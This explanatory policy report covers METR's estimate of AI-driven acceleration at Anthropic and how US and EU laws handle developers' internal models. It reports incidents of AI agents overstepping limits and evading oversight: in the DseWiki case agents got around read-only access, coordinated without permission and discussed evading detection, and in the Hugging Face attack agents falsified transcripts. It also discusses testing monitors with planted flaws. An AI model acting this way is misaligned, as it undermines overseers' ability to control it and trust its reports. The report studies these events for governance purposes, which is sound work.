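### Why the estimate is "about twice"

METR's main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

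The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis affect the estimate more. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models.

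| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

The overall judgement compares the pace in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 and rests partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so it is more than the benchmark result rounded up. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project agreed with the judgement.

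The ratio may be high partly because Anthropic started slowly. Naam argues that much of the company's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with the leading developers, and METR acknowledged that its growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low. In the example above, if the normal rate had been 12 points a year instead of 10, the current rate of 19 points would be about 1.6 times as fast instead of 1.9.

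METR's estimate could also be too high because the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic could double its progress on these tasks and improve much less at choosing which experiment to run next. But the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and progress speeds up further, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes.

### What the unreleased models changed

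Someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could have concluded instead that the company made one unusually large advance with Claude Mythos and then returned to its normal pace. The company's scores jumped with that model, but the rate of improvement could have been the same before and after. In a lasting acceleration, each later model would continue to improve faster than the old trend.

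METR could test this with unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones under the codenames METR received. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic's published documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR estimated 1.9 times because it included new, unreleased models.

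thezvi thinks that the new points rule out the explanation of a single jump. Brinsa describes the result more cautiously, as making a lasting change more plausible. The cautious version seems better supported, because three models over a few months are not many and the result varies so much with the assumptions behind the index.

METR dated each unreleased model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. If a company started using a model in May and released it in September, a chart of public releases would show that advance four months late. If the company didn't release the next model, the chart would omit it, even while employees were using it to build a third. A regulator relying on public releases could therefore notice an acceleration only after the models responsible had been used to help develop their successors.

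### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. This is a share of the speedup, not of the research. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. This is a simplification because the causes can reinforce one another. For example, a new employee may contribute more with better AI tools.

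METR was much more confident that training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, because compute was growing no faster than before. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a competing explanation. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of the acceleration came from AI. This doesn't directly contradict METR's finding about training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments. But it casts some doubt on the 80 percent estimate, and the public can't see all the evidence METR used to choose between these explanations.

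In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees used emoji reactions to vote on how much faster AI made them at their own work. In October, the average answer for the most capable internal model was about 12 times, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered this very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is different from the company's pace.

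Even if the employees were right, the company might speed up only slightly. If an experiment took one day to set up and five days to run, a researcher who set it up 12 times faster would finish in about 5.1 days instead of six. Researchers can use the time they save to run more experiments, but those need more computing power and may test worse ideas than the ones they would have tried first.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar objection to an earlier claim. It uses a strict definition of a fourfold speedup: Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which all its technical employees had no AI but did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. A claim of 12 times should attract even more doubt if it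 means the same thing, but the employees who clicked an emoji probably had a looser meaning in mind.

METR also looked for anything that might slow progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas, and found no significant bottleneck. This is one of its most important conclusions because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue, but METR wasn't confident in it. Its view changed several times as Anthropic provided more detailed information.

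### Anthropic's own risk reports

Anthropic had published its own accounts of these risks before METR's study, and METR had found problems with them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February risk report, where Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating R&D was very low.

METR thought the evidence didn't adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample, imprecise answer options and poor framing. It had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, which readers of the published summary had little chance of noticing. More fundamentally, METR criticized Anthropic for overlooking the danger of a large speedup before AI could do the research entirely by itself.

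METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate R&D in important fields and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR said that without this other evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. A company can also leave readers with little to check even if it redacts nothing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

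The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Readers could reasonably have taken this to mean any factor from 1.2 upwards. The private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

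METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main study, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and said the public report understated the acceleration overall. Cotra, who hadn't worked on the study, went further in a comment quoted by thezvi, saying that from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's safety policy, the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

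Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for that policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. On November 5, he announced Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of the pace of progress, including its position under the policy, "in the coming weeks". That analysis would be much more useful than the August report if it gave a central estimate and a range, so that readers could tell a factor of 1.97 from one of 1.3.

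### What Anthropic removed, and why

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its broadest conclusions about risk but redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and a detailed description of the data METR had seen. The redactions also limited how precisely METR could report its estimates of the acceleration.

Readers can therefore see the trend in the benchmark index, including results for unreleased models, and debate what it means. They can't check how METR reached the figure of 80 percent or why it found no serious bottleneck. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have read the same evidence differently, so excluding them matters more than it would if the evidence were clear.

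McCandlish explained the redactions by saying that information about what was driving the speedup was commercially sensitive, and that publishing it might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic was still weighing the arguments on each side. METR reported Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them, and said the public would have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", given how much was at stake.

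The second reason is serious. If Anthropic had found a much more efficient way to train models, describing it could help a less careful developer catch up. But withholding the description would also help Anthropic against its competitors, and ETV Bharat reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions protected the public rather than only the company.

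Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and points out that OpenAI has published much more detailed data about its internal use of AI. Google has begun to do the same. Their example suggests that Anthropic could safely publish more measurements, such as how often Claude succeeds at research tasks of different lengths. It doesn't show that the redacted evidence would be safe to publish, because outsiders can learn much less about a company's methods from a success rate than from an analysis of what is making its research faster.

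The roadmap argument is also a much weaker reason not to show the full report to a few people in confidence. A second evaluator could read the report and say publicly whether it agreed with METR, without revealing the details. thezvi suggests Congress should obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Members of Congress could then question Anthropic's reasoning, though this would make a leak more likely.

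### Embedded evaluators and the right to publish

In an essay published on September 12, during METR's study, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down. He also proposed that developers host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like its employees', and named METR as a suitable organisation. Altman said OpenAI also supported the idea. It was harder to agree on what the evaluators could publish, and this led to the dispute over editorial control described earlier.

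McCandlish said the November study was separate from Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and had begun well before it, so the study's heavy redactions don't show that Anthropic broke its promise. When a company may redact anything that isn't public, as in that study, an evaluator can lose much of its report. Anthropic's October 15 terms for embedded evaluators give the company a narrower right to redact.

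Those terms will be hard to apply to evidence about automated research, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and safety evidence. A new training method, for example, might explain why Anthropic's models are improving faster and also be what a rival would most like to know. If the narrower right still covers such methods, METR could again have to publish a conclusion without its supporting evidence. METR could object publicly, but readers would struggle to judge the objection without knowing what Anthropic had removed.

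Embedded evaluators could still improve on the November study in ways that don't depend on publication. They could grade a sample of research tasks themselves to check Claude's grades, and look for teams in which AI leads nearly everything. They could also report an acceleration sooner. METR's study took 11 weeks, and at least one new model finished training before it ended.

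## What the law requires developers to report about internal models

METR could study Anthropic's unreleased models because Anthropic agreed to it. A law can require disclosure from companies that wouldn't agree, but current laws require developers to report very little about internal models. The most important are California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education), and the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice. None requires a developer to publish a list of its internal models, and the DseWiki posts would probably have been too minor to report under any of them.

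These laws can require a company to report information to a regulator without being asked, or they can let the regulator demand it. To demand information, the regulator first has to know what to ask about, which is difficult when a model has never left the company.

### The three laws compared

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), while the European rules work differently.

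| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; many duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same, for models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York" | Providers of general-purpose models, with the strictest duties for models with "systemic risk" |
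| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments every three months, or on another schedule the developer chooses | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Risk assessment "along the entire model lifecycle"; coverage of unreleased models is disputed |
| Reportable incident | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident", with the same definition | "Serious incident", including a serious cybersecurity breach |
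| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, a report on each released model, and yearly anonymised incident information from 2027 | The same, with yearly incident information from 2028, plus a list of registered developers | A summary of training content; no automatic publication of incident reports |
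| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with a turnover of €30 billion could face a European fine of €900 million, while California could seek at most $1 million for one unreported incident. Both state laws require every developer of a frontier model to report incidents, but they penalize only those above the revenue threshold for failing to do so.

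### What California requires

SB 53 applies to a developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the computing threshold, whether or not it releases the model. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The framework must address risks from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

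The developer must also summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" and send the summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This is the law's most direct requirement to tell a regulator about internal models. The office may show the summaries only to staff with "a specific need to know", and the public can't obtain them through a records request.

The summaries may still leave out much of what outsiders would like to know, because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A risk qualifies only if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's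 control. A company whose agents led most of its AI research would have to disclose that fact only if its assessment treated it as a source of catastrophic risk.

Developers must publish the fuller report on a model only when they "deploy" it, which means making it available to a third party. They don't have to publish one for a model they use only internally.

SB 53 separately requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

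- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in "death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit this, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

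The deception clause is the most relevant to internal agents because it is the only one that can apply before anyone is harmed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits this clause when it describes the law as limited to incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophe.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The law's deception clause could be read to cover the hack, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified parts of their transcripts, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own monitoring. But OpenAI could reply that the known falsifications were small tests and didn't demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe.

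A report to California needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. SB 53 does not require developers to include transcripts or to warn the owner of an affected website. Even if the Medicare breach had qualified, OpenAI could have met its duty to California without writing to Services Australia.

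### What New York adds

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it much closer to SB 53, but Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists several remaining differences, including New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its register of developers.

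California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, starting when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. New York's period can therefore start before the developer has confirmed every detail. The RAISE Act's definition of an incident is too narrow to cover the Medicare breach, where the earlier start would otherwise have mattered.

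Before a large developer develops or operates a frontier model in New York, it must also file a statement naming its main owners and people the state can contact. It must renew the statement every two years and can face a penalty of $1,000 for each day it is late. The state will publish a list of registered developers. The public will be able to see from the list which companies are covered, but not which models they have.

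The office can write further rules, including on "post-critical safety incident information", so New York could require more detail after an incident without passing a new law.

### Can the EU AI Act cover a model that is never released?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a provider "placing" a model on the European market. Read literally, this would exempt a model that stays inside a company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, Lawfare, September 2026) argues that companies can't assume such models are exempt. It begins with the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's internal research model had the broadest confirmed role.

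A plausible legal argument supports her conclusion. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". A model becomes part of such a system when the company connects it to tools and internal software. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, if a provider integrates its own model into a system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would therefore cover most models that developers use internally for real work.

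*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memo for Apollo Research, examines four readings of the Act that would cover internal deployment. It tests them against objections based on the Act's exceptions, especially the one for scientific research.

The research exception covers only systems that a company builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It probably doesn't help a company that uses an agent to build its next product. Kwon and Casper think it fits systems built for scientific study, such as models that researchers make misbehave to study safety. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. That exclusion is more useful to a developer whose agent is still in training than to one whose employees rely on the agent every day.

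Recital 97 also has an exception. According to SAIG, an online guide to the Act, it generally excludes models used solely for "purely internal processes", but only if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and nobody's rights are affected. A model that sorts a company's meeting notes could qualify, but one that writes the training code for the next commercial model would have a much weaker case, because its work ends up in a product.

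Andrš therefore seems right that an unreleased model "may" fall under the Act, at least if the model does regular work inside a company in Europe. This is much less certain for a model used only in the United States. A company could also ask a court to follow the narrower wording of the articles, because a recital guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own.

Even if the Act applies to an internal model, the Commission may learn little about it. The Code of Practice requires a detailed Model Report when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper say that for a purely internal model, the company would mainly send the Commission its safety framework, which is only a "high-level description" of the company's processes. But if using a model internally counts as placing it on the market, as they read recital 97, the company should have to submit the Model Report too.

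### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper identified three gaps that could leave internal models without oversight. The legal texts support the existence of all three, though some are narrower or wider than the paper suggests.

The law's scope is least clear for unreleased models in Europe. Kwon and Casper emphasise that the state laws do not define the word "extensively". A developer's framework must describe how it reviews risks before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". A company could let 200 engineers use a model for a month and still call this testing. But the word appears only in that requirement. The duties to send summaries and report incidents apply to internal use of any extent, which limits the damage from this ambiguity.

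The phrase "any assessment" may be a bigger problem. California receives a summary of the assessments a company has made. The company's own framework largely determines when it makes them, so a framework that called for few assessments would lead to few summaries.

**Scheduled summaries can miss changes to a model.** Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system could be much more capable, but if the company judged each change to be minor, it would have nothing new to disclose until the next scheduled summary. Developers already work at this speed. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks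 before announcing it, a period that could fall entirely between two quarterly summaries.

Kwon and Casper describe the summaries as quarterly, but developers could file them less often. A developer in California may replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by informing the state in writing. In New York, the state has to agree to the change.

The European Code is better designed for this problem because it ties new assessments to changes in the model. For example, a company may have to update its report after giving a model "access to additional tools". But the company decides whether its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined", and it could make 20 small changes without treating any of them as material.

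**Regulators don't know which internal models exist.** Both states receive summaries without the test results behind them. Neither law provides a way to check whether a summary is accurate, although both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's register will help regulators identify companies, which is the easier task because few companies can afford to train such models. Finding out which models those companies have and what they do with them is much harder.

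The EU's AI Act may close part of this gap. It requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the computing threshold for systemic risk. The Commission should therefore learn that an unreleased model exists if the model falls within the Act's scope. Neither state law requires a similar notice.

Employees can also tell regulators what a company leaves out. SB 53 protects those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" if they report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. But an engineer who came across the DseWiki posts while doing other work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.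 The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the DseWiki posts?

OpenAI probably learned by June 21, 2026, that its agents were posting messages on DseWiki. The results below use that as the starting date.

| Law | Was a report due? | Deadline and recipient if it was | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | July 6, Office of Emergency Services | Whether the agents deceived OpenAI, and whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe |
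| RAISE Act | No, because it wasn't in force | June 24 if it had been, Department of Financial Services | The same questions, and a connection with New York |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably not, but OpenAI filed a report | June 26 for a serious cybersecurity breach, AI Office | Whether the model was within scope, and whether the incident was serious enough |

OpenAI easily exceeds California's revenue threshold. It hasn't said which model the agents used, but a recent flagship model would probably exceed the computing threshold too. The posts injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception clause could apply.

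Parts of that clause fit this case. The agents got around their read-only access, some of their messages discussed evading detection, and nothing suggests that OpenAI had designed the task to elicit such behaviour. But the clause applies only if the developer is deceived, and the public posts don't establish that the agents were trying to hide anything from OpenAI. They may only have been trying to keep the wiki's moderator from deleting their pages.

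Even if the agents did deceive OpenAI, California would have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The best argument that it did is that many agents had coordinated without their developer's permission, which could be dangerous in a more harmful task. The best reply is that these agents were sharing answers to research questions. OpenAI decides whether a report is due, and its transcripts might show whether the agents deceived it, but California wouldn't see them unless OpenAI volunteered them or the attorney general sued.

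California might still have learned of the posts from OpenAI's periodic summary, if the company treated them in its risk assessment as evidence that its agents could get around oversight. The public wouldn't know if California had learned of them this way.

New York's RAISE Act wouldn't change the result for a similar case in 2027, because it uses the same definition of an incident. If a report were required, the Act would only make it due 12 days earlier. The Act also requires a connection to New York, so it wouldn't apply if OpenAI had developed and run the model entirely outside the state.

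In Europe, the result depends first on which model the agents used. If OpenAI was already selling the model there, the Act covered it. If the model was unreleased, OpenAI could argue that the posts came from pre-release testing or development, especially since the researchers think the agents were in training or taking a test. The Commission could answer that the Act doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions and that the agents were working on the live web.

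The posts would also have to count as a serious incident. The Act's definition covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The Code, which OpenAI has signed, adds serious cybersecurity breaches and gives companies five days to report them. Weeks of repairs to a small wiki probably don't meet that standard. The attempts to tamper with the site come closer, but OpenAI disputes that they amounted to hacking.

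OpenAI sent the Commission a report anyway. This doesn't prove that the law required one, since a company may report a doubtful case to be safe. The report's date is unknown. If a report was due in June, the Commission had no power to fine OpenAI at the time, because its enforcement powers began on August 2.

### What regulators can ask for, and what they have done

The European Commission has the strongest right to request information. It can order providers to hand over documents and other information needed to show compliance, and can fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, it can run its own evaluation of the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to them.

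On August 29, the Commission used its power to request information for the first time, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of requests concerned safety and security, including outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq doesn't mention models that companies use only internally, so the Commission may not have asked about them.

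SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power. The office must review the incident reports that developers send and may review reports from the public. DseWiki's moderator could have filed a public report, but in June didn't know whose agents were responsible. Only the attorney general can sue over a suspected violation.

The public doesn't know how many reports California has received, because the law keeps them confidential. Starting January 1, 2027, the state must produce an annual report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents that the office has reviewed. The law doesn't require this report to cover the summaries of internal risk. If developers have reported no incidents, readers may learn little from it about whether the law is working, because the threshold for reporting is so high. Neither California nor the Commission appears to have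 announced a penalty under these rules.

Older American laws require disclosure in some cases. CNA explains that publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states also require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misleads consumers about safety. But no general federal law requires a developer to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in testing if the behaviour hasn't harmed customers or investors or exposed personal data.

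### Changes that would reveal more

On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to recommend changes by November 16. CalMatters reports that he asked how to require outside evaluators inside AI companies and independent checks of their safety frameworks. He also wanted the reporting duty to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The expanded duty would probably cover the Hugging Face attack and, depending on how lawmakers defined loss of control, could cover the DseWiki posts. Developers will have no new duties unless lawmakers adopt the recommendations.

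OpenAI has also called for SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement would fit the Medicare breach well, but it would probably miss DseWiki, where anyone could edit the pages and the agents took nothing confidential. Regulators would learn more only if the amendment also required developers to report what they found.

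Illinois's SB 315, which is similar to the California and New York laws, requires audits starting in 2028. An audit could check whether a company follows its own framework, which California currently has to take largely on trust. How much outsiders learned would depend on the auditor's access to internal models and on who received the results. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives regulators no enforceable right to information.

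One bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Federal law does not currently require this. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking reasonable precautions. Neither was law when CNA described them in mid-September.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill, would rely more heavily on requests from officials, who could ask for a developer's code, data and model weights. But its main sanction for developers who don't comply is a ban on deploying a model, which the bill defines as giving access "outside the custody of the developer". Kwon and Casper point out that a company could keep a powerful model in-house for years without facing that sanction.

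## Proposals for what developers should disclose

California and New York require developers to summarise the risks of their internal models, but neither state specifies which facts a summary should contain. In 2026, several groups proposed what developers should disclose. Four of the proposals are detailed enough to compare, and they differ most in who would check what a company reports.

### What developers would report, and to whom

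In April, Charnock and colleagues drew up 15 questions about models that developers use for "privileged tasks". These are tasks that shape a developer's research or core systems, such as generating training data or testing other models.

| Category | What the developer would report | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones and where they are better; scores on a few benchmarks; the share of computing power for running models in-house that goes to them | Whether abilities have jumped before a release |
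| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human steering; the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | How far a fault could spread before somebody noticed |
| Safety measures | Which safeguards apply; how the company has tried to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment | Whether the safeguards suit the risk |
| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond; staff rules; how it revises its practices | Whether anyone has planned for trouble |

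Charnock and colleagues would like answers to all 15 questions, but they prioritise four that they think would help outsiders a lot and take the company little work. These concern the gap in ability between internal and public models, the safeguards, the company's plans for responding to bad behaviour, and the share of pipeline changes that an expert reviews. The last is probably the most valuable because the answer is a number that outsiders can follow over time. A company could answer the other three with general descriptions that hardly change from one report to the next.

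Under one proposal, developers would report on their use of internal models every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. These reports would be separate from the document that accompanies each new model, because a company can use a model internally for months without releasing anything. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

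The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* in the same month. It proposes that developers write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, rather than on a fixed schedule. The report would argue that this use is safe. It would cover two dangers, a model misbehaving on its own and an insider misusing it, and would assess the means, motive and opportunity for each. On misuse, a developer might explain whether the model could help an employee steal the model's weights and whether anyone would notice the attempt. The institute designed the format so that one report would satisfy the rules of California, New York and the EU.

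*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law published in August by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, adapts the reports that public companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Each covered developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its AI R&D, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. The reports would include the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of autonomous outputs that a person had examined. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the agents had replaced, but only to supplement auditable figures.

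Developers would also have to report whether human oversight was still meaningful. One condition is that supervisors have time to assess "each distinct automated R&D action". Anthropic's online monitor alone analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If every decision counts as an action, no large developer could meet this condition, and every company would give the same answer. The regulator would therefore need to define "action" more broadly.

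The threshold in the Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint suits internal models better than the one in California's SB 53. SB 53 reserves many of its duties for developers with high revenue. The blueprint would cover any developer that has begun training a frontier model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year, which a well-funded company could do while it had almost nothing to sell.

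In late October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the group's framework in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. By then the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, was working out how the government should deal with developers.

In Apollo Research's November report, Pistillo and colleagues focus on how far people have given up reviewing AI research and making decisions about it. They want CAISSI, the federal centre for AI standards, to set up a task force to turn their suggested measures into a reporting standard.

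| | Charnock and colleagues | *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Pistillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers would report | Capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance | Means, motive and opportunity for misbehaviour and misuse, with an argument that internal use is safe | How much AI R&D is automated and how much of it people review | How well and how fast people catch problems, and which decisions agents can make |
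| To whom | Summary to the public, details to regulators and trusted evaluators | Regulators; insider-threat indicators mainly in confidence | Federal government, with public summaries on safety and oversight | Government in confidence, public reports, or both |
| How often | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | When a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change | The task force would decide |
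| Who would check | Evaluators or regulators, if they have access | Regulators and auditors could judge reports against the guide | Government examiners, or accredited private ones working for them | Independent evaluators, government assessors, or both |
| What it would inform | What outsiders should ask about next, and new policy | Whether to use the model internally | Whether to examine a company or tighten the standards | Whether the government should prepare for an emergency or intervene |

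Only the blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation combines regular reports with government power to inspect the underlying records and act on them. Under the blueprint, senior officials could halt a model's development or internal use for 72 hours in an emergency, and could ask a court to extend the order. The list from Charnock and colleagues could be adopted much sooner, since a company could start answering it right away, but they acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers.

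They also think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written report can embarrass a company later. But a company can still tell readers very little without saying anything false, as Anthropic did in August when it described how much AI was speeding up its research.

### Apollo's measures of the handoff

Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" for the process by which a company passes its AI R&D to internal agents until no person remains involved. They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next. They think agents already do most of the work, so policymakers will soon learn very little from measures of how much work agents do. For a single mathematical result, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, and they produced 130 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). By the report's rough estimate, one person reading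 full-time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to finish them. In such a project, the ratio of agent work to human work would be enormous whether people were directing it carefully or had stopped paying attention.

The proposal's main measure of review is the share of deliberately planted flaws that escape detection. For example, a tester might hide a backdoor in a code change and see whether anyone stops it. Other industries already do this. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and American clinical laboratories face sanctions if they don't process samples whose results the tester already knows.

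Suppose a tester plants 200 flaws across the work of a developer's agents. The automated monitors flag 170, and people catch 12 of the other 30. The remaining 18, or 9 percent of the total, go undetected.

The separate rates are more informative than the total. Monitors missed 15 percent of the flaws, and people missed 60 percent of those that reached them unflagged. If the company later relied on a weaker monitor that missed 60 flaws, and people still caught 40 percent of those, 36 flaws would escape. People may catch even less than 40 percent at a company like Anthropic, whose safety reviewers read mainly flagged work.

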